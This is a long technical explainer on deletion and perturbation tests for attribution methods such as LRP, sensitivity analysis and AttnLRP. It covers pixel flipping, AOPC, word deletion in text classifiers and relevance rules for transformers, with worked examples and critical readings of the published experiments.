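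Most of the published curves are averages over the threes and fours in the test set (1,011 and 983 images, according to the paper). Bach and colleagues first flipped only background pixels, starting with those that had the highest scores for the correct class, and the output for that class fell fast. In a 3, many of these pixels lie on the left, where an 8 would close its loops. Flipping them to black draws the missing strokes and turns the 3 into an 8. The result supports their decision not to grade heatmaps by the outline of the digit.

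The output also fell sharply when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels anywhere in the image, including outside the digit. It fell very slowly when they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero.

The researchers tested negative scores by computing a heatmap for a wrong class and flipping the pixels that counted most against that class. For images of 3, with 8 as the wrong class, the network classified the 3s as 8s when the number of flipped pixels was in a middle range. For images of 4, with 9 as the wrong class, the flips turned the 4s into what the paper describes as a noisy blob on top of a stick. The output for "4" dropped sharply, but the output for "9" rose only moderately.

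Bach and colleagues repeated the test on all ten digits to check that the result was not specific to threes and fours. They compared the output for the correct class with the highest output among the wrong classes. When they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, a wrong class soon had the highest output. The correct class's output fell much more slowly when they started with pixels whose scores were near zero. They also plotted a curve for randomly chosen pixels.

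For some individual digits, they flipped 1% of the pixels (about eight) at a time until the network changed its label. The new label varied among 7s and among 8s, because the nearest alternative depends on the handwriting. Flipping pixels towards a chosen wrong class produced images that a person could recognise as that class. In one case the heatmap for "1" had a negative patch just above the vertical bar of a 7, apparently because the bar was too short for a 1.

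### What a flip measures

Flipping a pixel can remove evidence for one digit and add evidence for another at the same time, because the network uses both black and white pixels as evidence. When flips turn a 3 into an 8, the drop in the output for "3" combines both effects.

Flipping also suits LRP-0 unusually well. A flip changes a pixel's value from xᵢ to −xᵢ, which is a change of −2xᵢ. As long as the same ReLU units stay active, the output changes by the derivative times this amount:

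Δf = −2xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = −2Rᵢ

The last step assumes that LRP-0 equals gradient times input, which is true if the biases keep their shares of the relevance. Flipping a pixel with a score of 0.3 should then lower the output by 0.6, and flipping one with a score of −0.3 should raise it by 0.6. Within this range, no order of flips can lower the output faster than the order LRP-0 gives.

But a flip is a large change and can switch units on or off. In the two-input network from the previous section, x₁ has an LRP-0 score of 5 at the input (1, 2), so flipping it should lower the output by 10. But the flip switches h₁ off, and the output falls by only 4, from 5 to 1. In the digit curves, the order given by LRP-0 still worked well after many flips, though the algebra doesn't guarantee this.

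The curves can't show that going back layer by layer improves on multiplying the derivative by the input, since the two give the same scores here. They also aren't evidence against sensitivity analysis. For a pixel of 1 or −1, the LRP-0 score and the derivative have the same size, so sensitivity analysis would have picked the same pixels as unimportant. Bach and colleagues compared only the random order and different orders taken from LRP heatmaps, without testing a rival method, and called the analysis "semi-quantitative".

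They also admitted that the choice of digits has a "mild bias" towards their method. Networks learn digits well, which makes the heatmaps informative, and people and networks probably rely on more similar features to recognise digits than to recognise natural scenes.

### From pixels to regions

A pixel in a colour photograph has no natural opposite, so it isn't clear what to replace it with. Bach and colleagues warned that each category might need a different mask. A grey box may hide a flower, but it won't hide a grey road or a koala's fur. They judged their heatmaps of photographs by eye.

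Samek and colleagues used random noise instead. They divided the photograph into small squares and replaced every pixel in a square with a value drawn from a uniform distribution, in which all values are equally likely. They counted a region as highly relevant if replacing its content "in arbitrary ways" lowered the output, so they didn't want to depend on one particular way of removing information. In the 2017 journal version, they add that the assumptions in a statistical model of natural patches could bias the test. They also acknowledge that noise produces images unlike those the network was trained on, and list this as a purpose of the design.

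Let r₁, r₂, … be the regions in the order of their relevance scores, highest first, and let g be the operation that fills a region with noise. The test produces a series of images, each with one more noisy region than the last:

x⁽⁰⁾ = x, x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, rₖ)

The order comes from the heatmap of the original photograph and stays fixed throughout. After L steps, Samek and colleagues summarise the curve by the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

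AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ) ⟩

Each term is the difference between the original output and the output after k steps. The angle brackets stand for the average over all images. The term for k = 0 is always zero, but it still counts toward the L + 1.

AOPC gives more weight to early drops because a drop at one step also appears in every later term. With L = 100, a lasting drop of 1 adds 100/101 to the AOPC if it occurs at the first step and 1/101 if it occurs at the last.

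The two-input network is small enough to calculate the AOPC by hand. Setting an input to zero takes the place of filling a region with noise. The input is again (1, 2), which gives an output of 5.

| Order of deletion | Outputs | Falls from 5 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 5, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 5 | 8/3 ≈ 2.67 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 5, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 5 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |

All the LRP rules compared on this network rank x₁ first and so get an AOPC of 2.67. Sensitivity analysis does too, since the derivatives are 5 and 0. A random order also scores well above zero, 2.17 on average, so an AOPC means little until one compares it with that of a random order.

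At the input (1, 3), the test does separate two LRP rules. The output is again 5, and LRP-0 still gives scores of 5 and 0. But LRP-alpha-beta with α = 1 and β = 0 now gives 2 and 3, so it ranks x₂ first. Deleting x₁ first produces outputs of 5, 3 and 0, for an AOPC of 2.33. Deleting x₂ first leaves the output at 5 until the last step, for an AOPC of 1.67. A random order averages 2, so LRP-alpha-beta does worse than chance here. Its scores do reflect that x₂ supplies 3 of the 4 units in h₂, but the rule ignores that x₂ also lowers h₁. These two effects cancel when x₂ alone is deleted.

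### Three methods on three sets of photographs

Samek and colleagues used two networks that other researchers had trained, each with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. One was trained to distinguish 205 kinds of scene, using about 2.4 million photographs from the MIT Places dataset. The other, a reference model distributed with the software package Caffe, was trained to recognise objects, using 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

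They tested the networks on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. For the scene network, they used test images from MIT Places and images from SUN397, another scene dataset, keeping only the SUN397 categories that the network had learned. For the object network, they used images from ILSVRC2012, the 2012 edition of the ImageNet competition. Each heatmap explained the class the network had predicted, whether or not it was correct, so the test needed no labels.

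Each region measured 9 × 9 pixels, or 0.157% of the image, roughly the size of the networks' filters (the small patches that convolutional units look at). The test replaced 100 regions, 15.7% of the image, and was repeated ten times with new noise each time. Samek and colleagues stopped at 100 regions because of the computing time. Two settings of the test took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

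The comparison covered sensitivity analysis, deconvolution and LRP. For sensitivity analysis, a pixel's score was the combined size of the derivatives for its red, green and blue values, without a sign. LRP ran with three settings taken from the 2015 paper: ε = 0.01, ε = 100, and α = 2 with β = −1. (Both papers write the alpha-beta rule with a plus sign, so their β = −1 is the same setting as β = 1 in the version with a minus sign.)

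Deconvolution is an earlier method by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus that also sends a signal backwards through the network. At a ReLU unit, an ordinary derivative passes through only if the unit was active in the forward pass. Deconvolution instead sets the backward signal to zero whenever it is negative, and so discards evidence against the class. It uses information about the particular image only at the pooling units, where it looks up which activation was largest. In a network without pooling, its heatmap would be the same for different images.

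LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second, clearly ahead of random order. Among the LRP rules, LRP-epsilon did slightly better than LRP-alpha-beta. The results were qualitatively the same when Samek and colleagues ran the networks in training mode, where dropout switches off random units.

Sensitivity analysis did worse than random order on SUN397 but clearly better than random on MIT Places, at least over the first steps, although the network was the same. Samek and colleagues suggest that SUN397 images lie outside the range of images the network learned from, so the derivatives describe a part of the function that training never shaped properly. They think LRP and deconvolution suffer less from this because these methods identify all the features that make up the object, not just the effect of small changes. The difference between the two datasets fits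 this explanation, but the paper doesn't test it, and the datasets may differ in other ways.

Another of their examples suggests how a sensitivity map could do worse than a random order. In a photograph of a scooter, the map marks the empty street, because adding something that looks like a motorbike there would raise the score. Filling the street with noise destroys little evidence of a scooter. If a map often puts such regions first, a random order will reach the useful parts of the picture sooner.

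The low score doesn't mean the derivatives are wrong. As Samek and colleagues note, other researchers had shown that a tiny change spread over a whole image can flip the network's label. Such a change has to move the pixels in a specific direction, whereas noise moves them in random directions.

All the methods had a smaller lead over random order on the two scene datasets than on ILSVRC2012. Samek and his co-authors attribute this to cluttered scenes, which contain evidence almost everywhere, so deleting regions in any order removes some of it. That explanation is reasonable, but the difference could also come from the scale of the networks' outputs, because the object and scene networks are different and AOPC has the same units as the output. Doubling a network's outputs would double its AOPC without changing the order in any heatmap.

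The same problem affects a smaller experiment in the paper, in which Samek and colleagues measured AOPC at different stages of training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images. AOPC correlated with the network's accuracy, and they propose that it could help to judge a network without labels. But networks usually become more confident as they learn, and a larger output can drop by more. AOPC is therefore safest for comparing heatmaps of the same network on the same images.

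The 2017 journal version repeats the test with regions of 1 × 1, 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 19 × 19 pixels. LRP-epsilon was best at every size, but second place depended on the size the testers chose. Deconvolution beat sensitivity analysis only with the 9 × 9 and 19 × 19 regions. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the networks' filters, which are 11 pixels wide. Deconvolution heatmaps contain many patterns that look like whole filters. Destroying a region about as large as a filter removes the filter's response, while destroying a single pixel barely affects it.

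### Did the test favour LRP?

Samek and the four colleagues who wrote the region study with him had also co-written the 2015 paper on LRP. They stress that LRP "does not artificially benefit" from their test. They argue that the test assumes only that a good heatmap ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification, an assumption unrelated to conservation.

They are right that conserving relevance does not in itself raise AOPC, because AOPC depends only on the order of the scores. Their results also support this, since LRP-epsilon did much better with ε = 100 than with ε = 0.01, even though it conserves far less relevance at ε = 100. Without a bias, a unit whose inputs sum to 1 passes on only about 1% of its relevance at ε = 100, and a unit whose inputs sum to 100 passes on half. At ε = 0.01, the same units pass on about 99% and almost 100%.

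But a test can favour a method in other ways. Take a linear model in which pixel i has the weight wᵢ and the value xᵢ. Replacing the pixel with random values that average m lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − m) on average. If m is close to the pixel value that the network receives as zero, the expected fall is about wᵢxᵢ, which is the contribution that LRP reports. Sensitivity analysis reports the size of wᵢ. Replacing pixels with noise therefore favours decomposition, as setting inputs to zero did in the investment example, at least when the noise averages close to zero.

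Sensitivity analysis is also at a disadvantage because its scores have no sign. If part of a photograph counts strongly against the predicted class, LRP gives it a negative score and puts it at the end of the deletion order. A sensitivity map may put it at the start because the derivative there is large, and replacing it with noise is then likely to raise the output. Some of LRP's lead may come from this difference alone.

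Gradient times input would have been a closer comparison for LRP than sensitivity analysis, because it also keeps the sign and measures contributions. Samek and colleagues didn't include it under that name, but LRP-epsilon with ε = 0.01 comes close to it in a network of ReLU units. The match isn't exact, since the networks also contain normalisation layers. LRP-epsilon did much better with ε = 100 than with ε = 0.01, which is therefore better evidence for the more heavily modified forms of LRP than the fact that they did better than sensitivity analysis.

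Samek and colleagues also say that they took the LRP settings from the 2015 paper "without having optimized the parameters". They are therefore unlikely to have fitted LRP to the test, although the same settings had already been tried on the same Caffe network in the 2015 paper, where the heatmaps were judged by eye. In the journal version, they added ε = 1, a value between the original two, and it gave the best results of all. Its score is weaker evidence because they chose it after seeing the results for the other two, but LRP had already outperformed the other methods without it.

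Finally, Samek and colleagues argue that the setup put LRP at a slight disadvantage. LRP was designed for classifiers with two possible answers, where an output of zero means the classifier is undecided. The networks in the test had many classes and were trained only to give the correct class the highest output. If such a network gives "cat" an output of 12 and "dog" 11, LRP divides the entire 12 among the pixels, even though the decision depends on a difference of 1. They kept the networks as they were, partly to see how well LRP would work in the usual multiclass setup.

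This does make LRP scores harder to interpret, but the test has the same limitation, because AOPC tracks only the output of the predicted class. If noise lowers the outputs for "cat" and "dog" by 5 each, the curve falls by 5 even though the network still scores "cat" above "dog" by the same margin. Bach and his co-authors had also tracked the highest-scoring wrong class in their test on all ten digits. The study didn't run the comparison on two-class networks, so it is unclear whether the multiclass setup hurt LRP more than the other methods.

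### Comparing LRP rules on Fisher vectors

Once there was a number for the quality of a heatmap, researchers could also use it to choose between versions of LRP. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, did this while extending LRP to Fisher vector classifiers, which they studied alongside deep networks. (Sebastian Lapuschkin was also the first author of the 2015 LRP paper, under the name Sebastian Bach.)

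A Fisher vector classifier is an older type of image classifier. It describes each of many small patches of an image with a list of numbers, called a local feature. It then compares these features with a statistical model, a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, and records how they deviate from it in one long vector, which it uses to classify the image. LRP goes through these steps in reverse, dividing the output first among the vector's entries, then among the local features, and finally among the pixels.

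The division problem of LRP-0 also arises here, because the contributions of different local features to one entry can cancel out. Adding the stabiliser ε is one remedy, but it loses or adds relevance. Another is to divide relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the contributions. This conserves relevance but discards the signs, much like the faulty rule that Bach and colleagues used as a counterexample.

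To compare the variants, Lapuschkin and colleagues altered local features instead of pixels. They replaced 10,000 features in order of relevance, in batches of 100, and measured the area between the original output and the curve of falling output. They repeated the process five times. The replacements came from a statistical model fitted to local features. According to the journal version of the region study, this kind of choice may introduce a bias.

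LRP-epsilon with ε = 100 performed best in *Analyzing Classifiers*, even though it breaks conservation. Large values had also done better than ε = 0.01 in the photograph study. A large ε mutes units whose inputs nearly cancel, which can improve the order of the scores while making their sum useless as an account of the output. It may therefore suit a user who wants to know which parts of an image mattered most, but not one who wants to know how much of the output each part supplied.

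## How is the test done on text?

A text network turns each word into numbers, and LRP gives each number a relevance score. The tester must combine these scores into one per word before deleting anything. Arras, Horn and colleagues were the first to apply LRP to text, in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016), and they checked the scores by deleting words. Their longer study, *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), added two more networks and another experiment.

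### From word vectors to word scores

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Arras and colleagues used word2vec, a public collection of vectors with 300 numbers each. To make these vectors, a training program repeatedly hides a word, averages the vectors of the words around it, and adjusts the vectors until the average predicts the hidden word. Words that appear in similar surroundings therefore end up with similar vectors. This similarity let the network assign relevance to "weightlessness", a word that never occurred in its own training documents.

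The network was small, with 800 filters that were each applied to two neighbouring words at a time. A max-pooling layer then kept only each filter's strongest response in the text, and the output for each topic was a weighted sum of these 800 maxima.

The test used a variant of LRP-epsilon with ε = 0.01. It divides both the bias and the stabiliser equally among a unit's inputs, so no relevance is lost. In the earlier example with contributions of 10 and −9.9 and ε = 0.1, the standard rule lost half of the relevance. This variant gives factors of 50.25 and −49.25, which add up to 1. At the max-pooling layer, all of a filter's relevance goes to the pair of words that produced its strongest response. Words outside these pairs get no relevance, so the heatmaps are sparse.

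A word's relevance score is the sum over the dimensions of its vector:

Rₜ = Σᵢ Rᵢ,ₜ

where Rᵢ,ₜ is the relevance of dimension i of the t-th word. If two dimensions have scores of 5 and −5, the word scores zero. That is the right total for a deletion test, since deleting the word removes both dimensions at once.

For sensitivity analysis, Arras and colleagues added up the squared derivatives instead. If a model multiplied every word vector by the same weights and added up the results, every word would have the same derivatives and so the same sensitivity score, regardless of the word's meaning. In the real network, the scores differ mainly because the filters select only some of the words.

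### Deleting words from newsgroup posts

The texts came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from twenty online discussion groups, with 11,314 posts for training and 7,532 for testing. The network's task was to classify each post by group. Arras and colleagues removed headers, punctuation and numbers and cut each post off after 400 words. The network classified 80.19% of the test posts correctly.

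They ran the deletion tests on the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words, deleting up to 50 words from each by setting the words' vectors to zero. They ordered the deletions by the words' scores in the original post. After each step they measured the share of posts that the network labelled correctly, not the size of its output. This puts all networks on the same scale, but a post can lose much of its evidence before the network changes its label.

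| Posts | Class explained | Words deleted first | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled correctly | True class | Highest scores | Accuracy falls |
| Labelled wrongly | True class | Lowest scores | Accuracy rises |
| Labelled wrongly | Predicted class | Highest scores | Accuracy rises |

LRP produced the largest change in all three experiments. On correctly labelled posts, sensitivity analysis did clearly better than random deletion.

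The effect of deleting the lowest-scoring words first depends on whether scores can be negative. Suppose the network assigns a post about illness in orbit to the medicine group when it belongs in the space group. For the class "space", the word "orbit" may have a positive LRP score, "the" a score near zero and "sickness" a negative one. "Sickness" is then deleted first, which may be enough to correct the label. Sensitivity scores are never negative, so the lowest ones belong to words like "the". Deleting these words changed the accuracy even less than deleting random words did. Most of the lowest sensitivity scores were exactly zero, as one would expect for words that no filter had picked.

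This experiment shows that unsigned scores can't identify evidence against a class. Derivatives could still be useful for this, because gradient times input has a sign. In a heatmap from the workshop paper by Arras and colleagues, "ride" counts strongly against every class shown except motorcycles, while sensitivity analysis marks it only as somewhat important.

The last experiment explains the network's wrong prediction and deletes the words with the highest scores for that class. Both methods are now tested on their highest-ranked words, which is fairer to sensitivity analysis. But, as with the photographs, sensitivity analysis may also put evidence against the predicted class at the top of its ranking, and deleting those words strengthens the mistake. Even when the mistake is weakened, accuracy rises only if the prediction changes to the true class rather than to one of the 18 other wrong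 classes.

As with the digits, the test suits the version of LRP used, which is again nearly equal to gradient times input. As long as the same filters stay active and pick the same words, setting a word vector to zero lowers the output by the word's LRP score minus its bias shares. In the experiments, the ranking remained useful even after dozens of deletions, when the active filters or the words they pick may have changed. Arras and colleagues didn't test gradient times input, so their experiments can't show whether LRP ranks words any better.

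The longer study repeated the experiments with filters that cover one word or three. Their accuracies were almost the same, 79.79% and 79.75%, but deleting the highest-scoring words lowered accuracy less in the one-word network than in the two-word and three-word networks. Arras and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the wider filters respond to phrases. The result also means that part of the drop comes from deletion's effect on neighbouring words, since a two-word filter then receives pairs in which one word is blank.

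The longer study also compares the methods without deleting words. It multiplies each word's vector by its relevance score, adds up the results to represent the post, and classifies the post by its nearest neighbours among other posts. With one score per word, accuracy was 78.5% for LRP and 77.7% for sensitivity analysis. With a separate score for each dimension, it was 80.8% and 79.9%. Weighting every word equally gave 62.1%. LRP's lead over sensitivity analysis is small, and any scores that favour topical words do well on this measure, even if the network didn't use those words.

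### Was a deleted word new to the network?

Arras and colleagues gave zero vectors to words in the posts that had no word2vec vector, so their network was trained on inputs that resembled deleted words. Samek and colleagues, in contrast, had filled photographs with squares of noise, which their networks had not seen in training.

This helps only partly, because unknown words in newsgroups are probably names, jargon and misspellings, which may be more common in some groups than in others. A zero vector could then be evidence for a topic rather than neutral. A post with its 50 most informative words blanked also differs from one with a few unknown names.

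Arras and colleagues also ran random deletions that skipped unknown words, which were already zero vectors. The curve was almost the same as for ordinary random deletion, so unknown words were probably too rare to affect the random baseline much.

It is unclear whether the network received the same input for deleted and unknown words. In the longer study, the researchers normalised the input by subtracting the mean of the training data, m, and dividing by the standard deviation, s. If they assigned zero vectors to unknown words before this step, an unknown word reached the network as a vector with every entry equal to −m/s. If they deleted words after this step, a deleted word was a vector of true zeros. The difference hardly matters if m was close to zero. The study describes deletion as setting the vector to zero "in the CNN input", which suggests that deletion came after normalisation,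 but the reason it gives for the spared words treats the two kinds of zero as the same. The workshop paper reports the same accuracy of 80.19% but doesn't mention normalisation.

### Ways to delete a word

Setting the vector to zero is one of several ways to delete a word. Each of them changes something besides the word:

- A zero vector keeps the length of the text and the positions of the other words. But it is usually not the vector of any word, and the network may respond to it in a way that has nothing to do with missing information.
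- Cutting the word out leaves only real words, but it moves all later words forward and creates new neighbours. In a film review quoted by Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, the decisive phrase is "very little positive". Cutting out "little" leaves "very positive", so the deletion creates evidence for the opposite label.
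- A mask or unknown-word token keeps the position and inserts a symbol with a vector of its own. If training included the symbol, as it does for models trained on masked text, the network has learned some response to it. If not, the vector is arbitrary.
- Blocking attention leaves the word in place but stops other words from taking information from it. This works only in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The remaining words then share the attention that the blocked word would have received, so their influence grows.

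The choice of how to delete a word also depends on the classifier. Arras and colleagues compared their networks with a linear classifier whose input is a vector of word counts for each document, weighted by how rare each word is and scaled to length 1. They left this classifier out of the deletion tests because removing a word from the counts has a different effect from setting a word vector to zero.

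### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Work on text often reports deletion tests under the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which became common through ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Let T be the words with the highest relevance scores, for example the top 10%. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without T)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(T alone)

where f is usually the probability of the predicted class. High comprehensiveness means that the network needed the words in T. Low sufficiency means that those words are enough to keep the output up, so lower is better despite the name.

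The two-input network from the earlier sections outputs 5 at (1, 2). If T contains only x₁, deleting it lowers the output to 2, so comprehensiveness is 3. Keeping only x₁ leaves the output at 5, so sufficiency is 0, the ideal value when deletion can't raise the output. If T contains only x₂ instead, comprehensiveness is 0 and sufficiency is 3.

The two measures can disagree when several words in a text support the same label. If a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", either word may be enough for a negative label. Each word then scores well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness, because deleting one leaves the other. A word can therefore have a low comprehensiveness score even if the network used it.

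Researchers usually calculate both measures for several sizes of T and average the results, and they also call this average AOPC. For comprehensiveness, it is much the same as the AOPC that Samek and colleagues used for photographs, but with coarser steps. For sufficiency, the deletions start with the least relevant words, and a smaller AOPC is better. An AOPC for text is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the order of deletion.

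### Why transformers need new rules

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token with a vector. In each attention layer, it computes three further vectors from every token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query q with the key kᵢ of each token i it can attend to, and scales the result:

uᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

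where d is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function turns these attention scores into weights that add up to 1:

Aᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The attention layer in a transformer outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σᵢ Aᵢvᵢ. If the test deletes a token by setting its vector to zero, and the layer has no biases, the token's key and value are also zero. Its attention score is then 0, and since exp(0) = 1, it still takes a share of the attention but adds nothing to the output.

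The older LRP rules divide the relevance of a unit that sums its inputs and applies a function to the result. Three operations in a transformer don't have this form: softmax, the multiplication of attention weights by values (and of queries by keys), and layer normalisation. In 2022, Ameen Ali and others proposed treating the attention weights and the denominators of the normalisation as constants, which leaves only weighted sums. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations also skipped the ordinary layers between the attention layers. With constant attention weights, relevance can reach a token only through its value vector, so a token that only steers attention towards another token receives no relevance.

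Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead derived a rule for each operation.

**Softmax.** Every output of softmax depends on every input. Softmax also returns equal weights when all its inputs are zero, so it isn't zero at zero. AttnLRP takes the slope of softmax at the actual input and leaves the rest of the relevance with a hidden bias. Raising uᵢ changes Aᵢ at the rate Aᵢ(1 − Aᵢ) and any other weight Aⱼ at the rate −AᵢAⱼ. Multiplying each rate by uᵢ and by R(Aⱼ)/Aⱼ, and adding up the results over all outputs, gives

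R(uᵢ) = uᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σⱼ R(Aⱼ))

For attention scores of 2 and 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has a relevance of 0, the scores get relevances of 0.54 and −0.27. The negative relevance makes sense because raising the second score would take attention away from the first token. The remaining 0.73 goes to the hidden bias, so relevance is conserved only if the bias counts as an input.

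Like LRP-0, this rule also depends on where zero lies. Adding 1 to both attention scores leaves the weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the difference between them, but it changes the relevances to 0.81 and −0.54.

When two numbers are multiplied, such as an attention weight and a value, AttnLRP gives each factor half the relevance. If the weight were 2 and the value 3, the product would be 6, and each factor would get 3. (Real attention weights are at most 1, but whole numbers are easier to follow.) Gradient times input would instead credit each factor with 6, a total of 12, so relevance doubles at every multiplication. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values, which average the effect of removing an input over all orders of removal. Removing the first factor lowers the product from 6 to 0, and removing the second then changes nothing, so each factor's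 average effect is 3.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a steady range. Doubling the vector leaves the result practically unchanged, so gradient times input adds up to almost zero. With typical settings, more than 99% of the relevance would go to a bias. AttnLRP passes the relevance of each normalised number straight back to the number it came from, as does Ali's constant denominator. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from a Taylor expansion around zero.

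The rest of the network uses LRP-epsilon. In vision transformers, the linear layers use LRP-gamma to reduce noise. One backward pass yields all the scores, whereas deleting tokens one at a time takes one forward pass per token.

Achtibat and colleagues present AttnLRP's rules as forms of deep Taylor decomposition. But they expand softmax around its actual input and normalisation around zero, and they assign some relevance to a bias term for softmax but not for normalisation. They have reasons for each choice, mainly that softmax isn't zero at zero. Still, this flexibility led Sixt and Landgraf to conclude that the theory could justify any explanation, so the case for AttnLRP depends on its tests.

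### Deletion tests of AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens or image patches with a baseline value, from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area means a better explanation, and a random order scores about zero. They explained predictions by an image transformer, ViT-B-16, on ImageNet photographs, and by the language model LLaMA 2-7b on IMDB film reviews and on next-word prediction in Wikipedia texts.

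| Method | ImageNet | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Ali's LRP, LRP-epsilon | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Ali's LRP, LRP-gamma | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

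AtMan suppresses attention to each token and measures the effect on the output. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by deleting many groups of inputs, scored 4.71 on ImageNet and was too slow for the language model.

AttnLRP came first on all three datasets, but for different reasons. On photographs, switching from LRP-epsilon to LRP-gamma raised the score of Ali's LRP from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP's new attention rules added only another 0.13. On text, where both methods used LRP-epsilon, the new rules made a larger difference. LRP also beat gradient times input, which is signed and did little better than random on text, so its lead here doesn't depend on comparison with unsigned scores, unlike its lead in the newsgroup experiments.

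Achtibat and colleagues concede that the altered inputs may be unlike the training data and that the result can depend on the baseline value. They used the area between the two curves because earlier work had proposed it as a more robust measure.

The researchers also checked whether the scores were highest on the answer when a model answered questions about a passage. On the language model Mixtral 8x7b, the highest-scoring token lay within the answer in 96% of cases for AttnLRP, 86% for AtMan and 50% for Ali's LRP. The full set of tokens with positive scores overlapped with the marked answer more for AtMan than for AttnLRP (0.83 against 0.72). This test measures plausibility and, as the researchers admit, assumes that the model relied only on the marked answer.

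In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) gave a language model the most important words of a text and asked it to rewrite the text so that a classifier would change its label. With OLMo2-7B, the rewritten film reviews changed the label in 97.8% of cases for words chosen by AttnLRP, 97.6% for gradient times input and 96.8% for both SHAP and LIME. No method led consistently across models and datasets. Giving the language model only the classifier's confidence, without any words, worked about as well (96.4%), so the experiment is not a sensitive test of word scores.

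### Relevance for positions

A transformer also needs information about the order of its tokens. Some models add a position vector to each word vector. Others, such as the LLaMA models, rotate every query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier methods ignore the relevance of this position information. For example, if a word vector contributes 3 to one dimension and the position vector contributes 1, a quarter of that dimension's relevance belongs to the position, and the earlier methods lose it.

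The method of Bakish and colleagues gives the position vector its proportional share of the relevance. In models that encode position by rotation, it collects half of the relevance that reaches each rotated query and key, in every layer. It then adds these amounts to the word's own relevance, keeping only the positive parts. Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules conserve relevance, but dropping the negative parts breaks conservation again. It also removes evidence against the class, and the ability to show such evidence had been an advantage of LRP in the newsgroup tests.

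They compared the method with AttnLRP on two tasks. "Generation" starts with an empty text and adds the highest-scoring words first. "Pruning" starts with the full text and removes the lowest-scoring words first. Both are closer to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness, because the text at each step contains the highest-scoring words. The table shows one of their two measures, which is based on the squared difference from the original output, so lower is better.

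| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position only | Word and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, generation | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| LLaMA 2-7B, pruning | 6.548 | 6.823 | 6.325 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, generation | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, pruning | 4.030 | 3.947 | 4.082 |

AttnLRP scores slightly better on pruning with Tiny-LLaMA, although Bakish and colleagues claim that their method beats it on every measure. The 51.41% improvement they report for their method on Tiny-LLaMA matches the position-only version, while the full method improved by 39%. With LLaMA 3-8B, which they used without further training, the gains were about 8% on multiple-choice questions and 3% on predicting the next word.

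Position relevance does surprisingly well by itself, which Bakish and colleagues take as a sign of how much earlier methods missed. But in models that rotate queries and keys, the name "position only" is not quite accurate. The relevance of a rotated query or key depends on the word it came from as well as its position, so half of it still carries information about the word.

On ImageNet photographs, they tested three sizes of the image transformer DeiT. When they masked the least relevant patches first, accuracy stayed higher with their method than with AttnLRP in every comparison, by 4 points on average for the predicted class. When they masked the most relevant patches first, each method did better in three of six comparisons. The position-aware scores were therefore better at identifying the patches that mattered least to the network's accuracy, but not reliably better at identifying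 those that mattered most.

### Controlling how much text remains

Ordinary deletion tests use only the order of the scores. A 2024 variant by Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan also uses their size, by rescaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and treating them as probabilities. In the sufficiency version, each score is the probability of keeping the word, so a word with a score of 0.8 keeps its vector in 80% of random draws and has it set to zero in the rest. The comprehensiveness version uses the same scores as the probabilities of deleting words.

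Huang and Chan found a flaw in this design. A method that gives words higher scores on average keeps more of them, so it can do well on the sufficiency version just because more of the text is left. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached 0.132 on sufficiency, where higher is better in this variant. DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference input back through the network, kept 20 words and reached 0.087, so it ranked below random scores.

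Their remedy is to raise all the scores of a method to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π:

(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words and sᵢ is the score of word i. Suppose one method gives two words scores of 0.64 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.7. The first method would keep 0.68 words on average and the second 1.6. For π = 0.5, the first method needs α = 0.5, which turns its scores into 0.8 and 0.2. The second needs α ≈ 3.4, which gives about 0.7 and 0.3. Both now keep one word on average and differ only in how clearly they prefer the first word. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

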